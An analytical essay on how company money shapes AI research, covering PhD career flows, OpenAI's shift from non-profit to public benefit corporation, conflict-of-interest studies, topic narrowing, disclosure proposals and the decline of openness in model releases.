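The two kinds of count differ because universities and companies reward different things. Academics need papers to earn degrees, jobs and grants, and a paper counts as one publication whether its computer time cost a few hundred dollars or millions. Companies earn money from models, and a detailed paper can help their competitors, which is one reason many now withhold code and data.

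Neither count fairly measures who contributes most to the science. Epoch AI chooses its models by hand and does not claim to have found them all. Its count can include five versions of a model that one company released in a year, but it leaves out a mathematical result that makes every model cheaper to train. The paper count has the opposite problem, because it gives a student's first publication the same weight as the paper that introduced the transformer.

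Citation counts are also hard to interpret. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while universities stayed well ahead. But Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, so the industry figure evidently excludes papers that companies wrote with universities. Companies have become less prominent in the most cited research but still contribute to it.

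### A partial return to universities

The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's chapter on education. The chapter also gives a 2024 figure of 62.75%, but this is not comparable with the peak because its base includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.

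| New AI PhDs taking jobs in | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 362 | 442 |

In the chapter's data, the number of PhDs going to industry was flat, so industry's share fell, and academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. The chapter's summary is wrong on both points when it says that industry's share "stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia.

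Stanford HAI concludes that the figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. The figures show that companies no longer absorb every increase in the number of new AI PhDs. But they cover only new graduates, so they cannot show whether senior professors are still leaving, and the academic jobs they count may include temporary research posts. Nearly two thirds of new AI PhDs still go to companies, about three times the share in 2004. Universities may now keep more young researchers without being any more able to build a leading model.

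### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI began as an attempt to do leading AI research outside this system. In its December 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) called itself a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It argued that this freedom would let it concentrate on benefiting people. It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet.

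These promises were close to Merton's norms of communism and disinterestedness, but the founders allowed from the start that safety might limit sharing. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day, and that copy calls for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", and it is unclear when or why it was removed.

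In March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and moved most of its staff into it. Brockman and Sutskever, writing for OpenAI (2019), said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that the laboratory had decided to grow much faster than planned. They said it would need billions of dollars for compute and for "attracting and retaining talented people". Donations had paid for the early work, but investors expect a return and company researchers expect shares.

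The new arm was a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. The non-profit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The new company then had about 100 employees. OpenAI still intended to work on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

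OpenAI did not keep to that order. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reached $1 billion in revenue within a year, long before anyone agreed that it had built AGI. In October 2025 it turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company at the time of the change, and Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, so people who do the research can gain directly when the company's value rises. All of these shareholders own ordinary shares, with no cap on returns. OpenAI again said it needed to raise capital and attract talent.

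The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But under the 2025 arrangement, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the company's board, with a second due to leave that board within a year. Most of the people who are supposed to hold the company to its mission are therefore also responsible for its commercial success. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance.

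In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It was earning $2 billion a month, testing advertisements and planning a "superapp" to combine its products. The company described access to compute as a strategic advantage. In June it filed preliminary paperwork that could lead to a stock market listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but it had not yet decided on the timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

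OpenAI's stated mission, to make advanced AI benefit humanity, has hardly changed, but its view of money has reversed. In 2015 the founders thought that financial obligations would get in the way of the mission. In 2019 OpenAI accepted investors because it needed money for compute, but it capped their returns. By 2026 the company was presenting commercial growth as the way to spread AI's benefits.

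OpenAI's argument that it needed investors to pay for computing power is strong. Nothing from the 2010s suggests that a laboratory funded by donations could have stayed among the leaders, and a non-profit that fell behind might have had little influence over how others used the technology. But OpenAI needed the money because it had chosen to build the most capable systems itself, and other useful research would have cost far less. And as long as some competitor can spend more, the same argument can justify almost any further concession to investors, including removing the cap on their returns that OpenAI had offered as a safeguard.

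### What the companies paid for

Companies have paid for a lot of good research. DeepMind's protein work, which won a Nobel Prize, is one example. Yue examines another, distillation, which makes a small model imitate a large one so that it runs faster and needs less memory. Researchers at Cornell developed the idea in the 2000s. Hinton's team at Google had the data and machines to extend it to neural networks and show that it worked at scale. Their 2015 paper had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. Google wanted efficient models that could run on phones, but the work also continued Hinton's academic research.

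Yue found that papers at top AI conferences received an average of 115 citations if they had a company author, compared with 38 if they did not. Most of the gap exists because companies hire researchers whose work is already widely cited. To allow for this, Yue compared papers that the same person had written with a university team and with a company team. The papers written with company teams still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method, and the effect was larger at companies with more research resources. Company involvement also moved researchers towards subjects of commercial interest.

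This is better evidence than a simple comparison of companies and universities, but it does not fully isolate the effect of company resources. Researchers may take their most promising ideas to the employer with more powerful computers, and a famous company's name alone may attract citations. Citations also measure how much other researchers use a paper, not its value to the public.

Academics benefit too. Many university groups build neural networks with free software that companies developed, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Customers get products that a university would have had little reason to make. Thompson, whose figures had shown how far academia had fallen behind, told Eastwood that industry's success was not "something to vilify", because it meant cheaper and better products and services.

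Careful work on a smaller budget can narrow the gap with leading companies, but it has not yet put a non-profit in the lead. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with about a ninetieth of the parameters of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The institute relied on careful selection of training data, and Stanford HAI judges the two models comparable on several benchmarks, including a school mathematics contest. That assessment is generous, since the accompanying chart gives the Olmo 3 family 78.1% on the contest and Grok 4 92.7%.

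Universities could not have paid for the largest models out of their own budgets, but governments perhaps could have. They already fund particle accelerators that no single university could afford, and Ahmed has suggested an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Chinese government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have supported the training of large models to an extent that Besiroglu and colleagues call unrivalled. In the United States, a task force proposed a national computing resource for AI researchers in 2023, costing $2.6 billion over six years, which is less than a fortieth of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 funding round.

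## Does company money change what researchers study and find?

Companies pay for much of AI research and stand to gain or lose from what it finds. Under Merton's norm of disinterestedness, researchers can have a stake in a result, so taking a company grant does not in itself breach the norm. The norm fails if the money leads researchers to report what the sponsor would like, or if it weakens the checks that keep them honest.

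Critics often fail to separate three claims: that company ties are common, that they shift the topics researchers choose, and that they bias findings. *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) starts with figures on who pays for research and ends by describing researchers who think "within the architecture of corporate possibility". There is plenty of evidence that ties are common, and a fair amount that company research covers a narrower range of topics. Hardly anyone has tested whether company ties bias the findings of AI papers.

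### How common are company ties?

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Company authors were most common at the leading conferences, appearing on 35% of papers at one of these, EMNLP, compared with 18% of workshop papers.

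Bosten and Kleinberg count the affiliation itself as a conflict of interest, and they stress that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. They did not test whether papers with company authors reach different findings. Their count also groups very different cases together, including 1,574 papers that company employees wrote without an academic co-author, where readers can see on the first page whom the authors work for. It omits professors who list only a university but whose laboratories run on company grants.

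Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share of papers that named a company as a funder rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of all papers from 2018 to 2022. The company figures are a minimum because authors sometimes omit a funder.

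Ties to companies look far more common over a whole career. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and could establish the funding of 149. Of these, 52% had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The figure rose to 84% when they added past jobs, internships and student fellowships. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI and whose ties they could establish, 32 out of 33 had at least one of these ties.

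That last figure counts even an internship from long ago as a tie. About 58% of the ethics group had received a company grant or award, about the same share as among all the AI professors, so the data don't suggest that companies singled out their potential critics. Depending on what counts as a tie, the share with company connections ranges from a tenth of papers to five in six professors.

### Narrower subjects

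Houssard compared the topics of roughly 9,000 AI papers that came with code. University teams wrote about 80% of them, company teams about 5% and mixed teams the rest. The papers came from three busy fields (computer vision, language processing and programs that sort items into categories) and one declining field, expert systems.

Houssard measured variety with Shannon entropy, a number that rises as papers spread more evenly over more topics. It is the sum of each topic's share of the papers multiplied by the logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. Suppose university teams publish 25 papers on each of four topics. With logarithms to base 2, their entropy is 2. If company teams cover the same four topics but publish 70 papers on one and 10 on each of the others, their entropy is about 1.36. Because a larger group will touch on more topics by chance, Houssard drew a thousand random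 samples, each the size of the smallest group, and averaged the results.

University papers were more varied in all four fields. Papers with a company author also combined topics in more conventional ways, and mixed teams resembled company teams rather than university ones. Houssard infers that a single company author shifts a project towards company interests. The comparison cannot establish this because it does not follow researchers over time, and some may have shared the company's interests before collaborating. For example, a professor who already works on online advertising has more reason to collaborate with Google than one who works on formal logic.

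Houssard also found that university teams went on to "fully" publish 23.2% of their papers and company teams only 4.7%, but this result is harder to interpret. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and Houssard writes about journals without explaining how the count treats conference papers. The gap may show only that company researchers have little use for journal articles, not that they avoid peer review.

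Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, reached a similar result about topics with a different method, using software to infer the subjects of AI preprints from their words. They found that the field had stopped becoming more varied, and that research with company involvement was less varied and more influential than university research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning and did less work on other methods, on social and ethical questions, and on uses in areas such as health.

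Klinger and colleagues worry that AI could get stuck with an inferior technology, as typists did with the QWERTY keyboard. A company that keeps an unfashionable method alive bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits if the method later proves useful, so no single company has much reason to do it. Neural networks show why this could matter. Researchers had many of the key ideas by the 1980s but lacked the computers and data to use them at scale until the 2010s.

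A more innocent explanation for the narrowing is that deep learning worked. It later produced ChatGPT and its successors, and researchers would probably have crowded into it without any company's encouragement, though perhaps not to the same extent.

Company money and public money may also differ less than critics suppose. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for unfunded papers. They report that company-funded papers favour recent work, but the papers they cite are only about seven weeks newer on average than those cited by publicly funded papers (4.79 years old, compared with 4.92). They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites itself more than other papers cite it, but by the same measure, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers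 each favour their own kind even more.

Company money may also affect what researchers think makes a paper good, which counts of topics don't measure. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. Performance was presented as desirable in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and one paper discussed the harm it might do. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of these papers with a company-affiliated author rose from 24% to 55%.

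Birhane and colleagues argue that the field defines performance and efficiency in ways that favour people who are already powerful. They make a good case that influential papers neglected social questions, but they do not show that companies caused this neglect. Researchers had learned from DARPA's contests to prize high scores long before the technology companies arrived. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) looks for such values across computer science but leaves their connection with funding to future work.

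### Selection or influence?

A company can increase the share of research that favors it without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose ten honest laboratories each publish one paper a year on whether a product is harmful, and five of them use a method that tends to find little harm. If the company gives grants to those five and they double their output, two thirds of the new papers will find little harm, up from half, although no researcher has changed a method or a conclusion. This is selection, whereas influence would mean that the money changed what a researcher did, for example by leading her to drop an awkward question.

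If companies influence researchers, those researchers are failing to meet the norm of disinterestedness. If companies instead select which work to fund, the literature will lean their way even if every researcher is scrupulous. Peer reviewers are unlikely to notice this bias because they judge papers one at a time, and each paper may be sound.

Company and university research differ, but company money may not be the cause. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, studied AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020. Company teams' papers from 2015 were about 74% more likely than university teams' papers to be among the most cited 10%. University teams did more unusual work, measured by how rarely other papers cite the same combinations of sources. The median university paper of 2020 scored 2.8 times as high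 on this measure as the median company paper. Both advantages remained after the researchers allowed for subfield, team size and seniority.

An unusual paper is not necessarily a good one, and a paper may be highly cited simply because it introduces a popular tool. Still, the pattern is surprising, because unusual papers in other sciences tend to attract more citations, at least eventually. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may move so fast that papers overlooked at first are soon obsolete. If so, the field may be wasting some of its most original university work.

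Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar citation advantage for company-funded papers, which had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for publicly funded papers and 10 for unfunded ones. They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with only 4% of publicly funded ones, but this comparison is misleading because it relies on the h5-index, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers have at least *n* citations each. A larger group of papers usually has a higher index, so in effect a publicly funded paper needed 893 citations to count as high-impact, while a company-funded paper needed 570.

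Liang and colleagues agree with Houssard that mixed teams behave like company teams, but their full statistical model places mixed teams between company and university teams in how unusual their work is, and somewhat closer to the university teams. Who leads a mixed team seems to matter more than who else is on it. When the first and last authors, who usually direct the research, both came from universities, a mixed team's papers were more unusual and less cited, like other university papers. When both came from companies, the reverse was true. This is evidence against the idea that one company author is enough to change a project, although academics may still have a sponsor in mind when they choose which projects to join.

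The best evidence that companies influence research is Yue's finding that the same people chose more commercial subjects when they wrote with company teams. Differences between researchers cannot explain that result, but researchers may take their commercially useful ideas to companies and keep the rest for their university groups. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company, which would help to show whether their interests change.

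### From topics to findings

Medicine has evidence, which AI lacks, on whether company money affects what researchers find. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. It found that studies with drug company money tend to produce results that favour those companies. They also cite a 2007 analysis of nutrition research, in which studies fully funded by companies were seven times as likely as those without company money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion.

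These results do not apply directly to AI, because a drug trial typically tests the sponsor's own product, while many AI papers propose a general method that other people can try if the code is public. The parallel is closer when a company compares its own model with a rival's, or pays for research on whether its product harms users. A company author could then choose a test that favors the product, or leave a disappointing result unpublished, without falsifying anything.

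Companies accept that funding can bias research when the money comes from a competitor. In 2017 Google questioned a critical report by the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog, by pointing out that Google's rival Oracle had funded the group.

Within AI, most of the direct evidence comes from individual incidents. Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult policy and public relations staff about papers on some topics, according to documents leaked in 2020 and cited by Abdalla and Abdalla. Some employers have blocked papers outright. VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common* reports that Google employees complained of "unprecedented research censorship" over the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. These cases show that companies sometimes try to shape what their own staff publish, but not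 how often this happens or whether the pressure reaches academics who take company grants.

Social media research is a close comparison, because many of the same companies are involved and academics depend on them for data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties from the previous three to five years, the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could identify a company link from the article itself in only 20% of all the articles.

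Only 21% of the authors had ties to companies, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. These ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. Social media companies presumably prefer research on users' mistakes to research on platform design.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether companies changed these researchers' priorities or chose people who already shared theirs. They also compared broad topics rather than conclusions, so they have not shown that company ties lead to more favourable findings, even in this field. Strong precedents in other sciences make it reasonable to suspect biased findings in AI, but nobody has yet established that such findings are widespread in AI.

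### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with the best-known case of an industry distorting science. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in over 400 newspapers and set up a committee to pay for independent research. By 1986 its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, claimed to have awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this science was sound, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking, such as the basic biology of cancer. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. They also paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including pet birds.

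Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in AI. The large technology companies began funding ethics research as their reputations declined in the late 2010s. They helped found the Partnership on AI, a body meant to develop good practice, but the human rights group Access Now left it after seeing no change in the companies' attitudes. The companies also sponsored the main conferences. Between 2015 and 2019, only one ethics workshop at the NeurIPS conference had no organiser from a big technology company, and that workshop featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

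Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to the New Statesman (2021). That is unfair, because Abdalla and Abdalla state that they are not accusing the companies of intending to manipulate research. They think that people who depend on a sponsor can absorb its outlook without anyone planning it. They also concede that the comparison with tobacco companies is imperfect. Most people believe that technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to blame a death on cigarettes than to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy. Abdalla and Abdalla chose tobacco partly for its shock value, because academics who read early versions could not see how funding might sway research.

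The comparison with tobacco companies is weakest on intentions. The public learned what those companies wanted from their grants only when lawsuits made internal files public in the 1990s. Without those files, the Council for Tobacco Research might still look like a generous supporter of cancer research. This is a reason to be wary of technology companies' generosity, but it is not evidence against them, since an honest sponsor would look much the same. According to the New Statesman, a leaked document showed that Google planned to enlist "academic allies" against European proposals to increase competition in digital advertising. But that was a plan to lobby on regulation, not to change the results of AI research.

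*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a blog post about philosophers with ties to the AI industry, argues that their conflicts of interest are real but insignificant. Most philosophical work on AI is critical and covers topics such as biased algorithms, mass surveillance and unemployment, so if companies were trying to buy a favourable literature, they have had little success.

This is a strong point about philosophers, but they can do their work without a company's data or computers. It also covers only whether researchers criticise AI, whereas the tobacco industry gained from shifting research to other questions. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that computer scientists reduce fairness to a mathematical problem. A researcher can criticise a biased face recognition system and propose a correction without asking whether the company should sell it to the police.

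### Would disclosure help?

Bosten and Kleinberg propose a simple rule requiring authors to declare their conflicts of interest, in a statement or checkbox, when they submit a paper. The code of ethics of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences and journals they studied, doesn't require this, although academic journals routinely ask the same authors for such a declaration.

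It might also achieve little if nobody checked the answers. The journals in the social media study already require disclosure, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties for 42% of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests. Some authors may have thought that a past joint paper with a Meta employee did not count. But authors failed to disclose funding and collaboration at similar rates, so confusion about collaboration alone does not explain the omissions. Academics with recent company ties also handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and the published articles mentioned none of these editors' ties.

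Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a fuller declaration of their own. It includes a small Meta grant that named one of them but paid him nothing, a paid talk at Amazon, and conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for. Journals could ask for this much detail and check a sample of declarations against public records, as the study did. But when Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared those records with editors' CVs, they found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

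Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete list of funders online, but they do not think disclosure is enough, since it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. They would accept company money for work on technical problems, where they think it does less harm, but would require anyone who studies technology's effects on society to be financially independent. To support that independence, they suggest separating AI ethics research from computer science departments.

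Abdalla and Abdalla underrate one advantage of disclosure. Researchers can't compare the findings of company-funded and independent studies, as Cochrane's reviewers did for drugs, without knowing who paid for each study. Reliable declarations would let them find out whether AI has the same problem as medicine. Declarations would do much less about companies' influence on which topics get studied, because a reader who learns of a conflict of interest can re-examine a result but not a study that nobody carried out.

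Financial independence would do more to protect neglected questions, but at present researchers who turn down company money can lose access to company systems. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good have to accept a conflict of interest. They believe legislation could force companies to let unaffiliated academics study those systems, which would give researchers one less reason to take the money.

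## What has happened to openness and credit?

The trade secrecy that outside academics now face is fairly new in AI. Few companies have come closer to Merton's norm of communism than Google did in June 2017, when eight researchers working there published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They described the network in enough detail for a competent outsider to rebuild it, trained it on public collections of translated sentences, and put their code online. They also reported that training took three and a half days on eight processors. Google patented the design, but the patent was public, and OpenAI soon began building its GPT models on the same idea.

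### From open papers to embargoes

OpenAI was the first leading laboratory to retreat from this practice openly. In its 2018 charter, it warned that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a given text in passable prose. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built a model of the same size from the published description, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

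With GPT-2, OpenAI held back a model but explained the method. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone could pay to use the model, but OpenAI's long technical report left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to favour openness in its early years, and that competition was, for the moment, a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

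Google stayed open longer. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a news report based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. They described a tougher vetting process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of them said.

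The company told the Financial Times, which first reported the story, that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. It still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The account of the new rules comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom had left, but the company did not dispute the embargo in its reply.

Three former researchers said that DeepMind was also most reluctant to release papers that made Gemini, Google's own model, look worse than its rivals. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models too. This is more serious than a six-month delay, after which other researchers can still read the paper. If such papers never appear, the published record makes the models look better than the full evidence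 would, even if every published sentence is true, as Ziman expected of industrial research.

### How much companies disclose

Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and only four came with open-source code. The other 11 had code with restrictions on its use, or their status was unclear. In 2020, about as many models had open-source code as had none. The most common way to release a model in 2025, used for 45 of the 95, was through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest systems.

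Companies can disclose more than code. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have compiled since 2023, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One original indicator was whether the developer disclosed what it paid the people who labelled its data. Others concern computing power, testing, and what happens after release. A developer earns points for disclosing its conduct, whether or not that conduct is good.

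AI companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the fall as a reversal of earlier progress. It finds companies most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

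The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators in 2025 and made several old ones harder to satisfy. The team also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. A change in method also affected the earlier rise. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team asked developers to submit reports instead of relying on its own searches, and much of the improvement came from information that developers disclosed for the index. In 2025 only seven of the 13 companies submitted a report, and the team wrote the other six itself.

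Individual companies' scores are somewhat better evidence, because they do not depend on which other companies took part. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025). Drops of that size probably reflect more than stricter marking. Still, the index is stronger evidence that disclosure is poor than of how fast it has declined.

### Trying to reproduce a result

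Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 90% on a mathematics test because of a new training method. An outsider might want to check the score and whether the new method explains it. The table shows what she would need, and whether she could get it, for two cases. One is a typical model available only through a company's interface, and the other is Olmo, the family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

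| What the outsider needs | Interface only | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions and scoring program | Sometimes | Yes |
| The exact model that took the test | While the company keeps it running | Yes, to download |
| The model's size and design | Rarely | Yes |
| The training data | No | Yes |
| The training code and settings | No | Yes |
| Copies of the model saved during training | No | Yes |
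| Enough computing power to train it again | No | No |

A researcher can check the score of a company's model by sending it the test questions, but only if the company has not changed or withdrawn the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, an early model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about a hundred papers had relied on it, and OpenAI then kept it available to researchers.

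Even if the score holds up, she can't tell what produced it. The model may have seen the test questions during training, or the gain may have come from better data rather than the new method. With Olmo she can search the training data for the questions, then start from a saved copy, repeat the later stages of training without the new method, and see how far the score drops. Complete openness lets anyone who can raise the money test a laboratory's explanations, but the richest laboratories keep an advantage because repeating the whole process takes a large cluster of processors and more money than most university groups have.

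### Competition or safety?

A company may keep its research secret to protect its lead or to protect the public, and outsiders can't always tell which. OpenAI gave both reasons for its secrecy about GPT-4 in a single sentence. The two motives should still lead to different behaviour.

A company worried about harm should hold back whatever would help someone cause it, such as a method for defeating a model's safeguards. It has much less reason to hide a finding that its model is worse than a competitor's. It should also be willing to show sensitive details in confidence to regulators or independent experts with no product of their own, and to say what would have to change before it published them. A company protecting its lead will want to keep secrets from everyone for as long as they are valuable.

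Secrecy is also more believable as a safety measure when it costs the company money. Sherwood News reported that in 2026 Anthropic limited the full version of its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. That meant turning away paying customers, although the announcement also advertised how capable the model was.

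By these standards, safety explains most of what OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company had no product to protect, published the method and released the model in stages as it looked for misuse. Competition explains DeepMind's embargo better than safety does. A delay can give others time to prepare for a dangerous technique, but that does not explain why the laboratory would hold back results that made Gemini look bad. Both motives help explain what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, and Sutskever ranked competition first.

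Some people in the industry would reject the distinction. They think that racing is dangerous, so keeping competitors from learning how to build a powerful model makes everyone safer. This may be right, and even a parameter count can help a rival decide what to try. But the same argument would justify keeping almost anything secret, and secrecy is always also the policy that makes the company the most money. A company that relies on this argument should at least let someone with no stake in the company judge whether it applies. Military work is another reason for secrecy, since staff cannot publish what they do on classified networks.

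### Physicists and geneticists

The precedent usually cited for keeping research secret on safety grounds is nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, saw that if a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. As Spencer Weart relates in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish their measurements of these neutrons, so that Nazi Germany would not learn of them. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results in the spring of 1939. Szilard and Fermi then published theirs.

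The physicists succeeded in keeping uranium research secret in 1940, once the war had begun. Journal editors sent papers on uranium to a committee set up by the American physicist Gregory Breit, and authors agreed to withhold the sensitive ones. The journals recorded when each paper had arrived, so the authors could still claim priority when the papers appeared after the war. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing anything about fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

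This history partly supports AI companies, because it shows respectable scientists abandoning openness for good reasons. But the physicists' arrangement was very different. They feared one particular enemy, kept a narrow subject secret, and left the decision to a committee of fellow scientists with nothing to sell. An AI company makes that decision about its own work and can keep secret whatever it finds useful to hide. Szilard's attempt at voluntary restraint in 1939 is just as relevant, because it failed when one group refused to take part, and the Brown graduates defeated OpenAI's attempt in much the same way.

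The life sciences are a better comparison for commercially motivated secrecy. For *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 2,167 life scientists at American universities. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, for reasons that included applying for patents, protecting their lead, and slowing the spread of unwelcome findings. About 9% had refused to share results with other academics. The odds of delay were roughly three times as high among those commercialising their research.

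In *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002), Eric Campbell and colleagues asked geneticists about requests for data or materials behind published papers. Of those who had made such requests, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, although only about 10% of all requests were refused. Because of these refusals, 28% of geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published research. Among those who had withheld something, the most common reason was the effort of supplying it (80%), and more than half wanted to protect their own chance to publish further papers.

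DeepMind's six-month embargo is about as long as the delays that a fifth of academic life scientists admitted to, though those scientists had far less money at stake. Researchers withheld work before AI companies did, but the companies changed who decides to withhold and how often it happens. The geneticists refused individual requests, in a field where most requests still succeeded. At the leading AI companies, managers withhold data and code as a matter of policy, and hardly anyone outside asks for them. Judging by how little people object, the norm of sharing has weakened most for data and code. People complain about the general decline in openness, but they are no longer surprised when a company releases a model without disclosing its parameter count.

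### The open-weight exception

Many companies still release models with open weights, which means anyone can download the model's learned parameters. In Stanford HAI's count of notable models from 2025, unrestricted open-weight release was the second most common type of release, after access through an API. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering, along with a paper on how the company had trained it. Other groups reproduced parts of the method within weeks.

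Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings, retrain it for a new purpose and keep a copy that nobody can withdraw. But the weights do not reveal how the developer made the model. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains test questions. Meta's transparency score of 31 was for Llama 4, whose weights anyone could download subject to a licence. Calling all these models "open" also hides differences in how people may use them. Stanford HAI separates models that anyone may use freely from those limited to research and those with other conditions.

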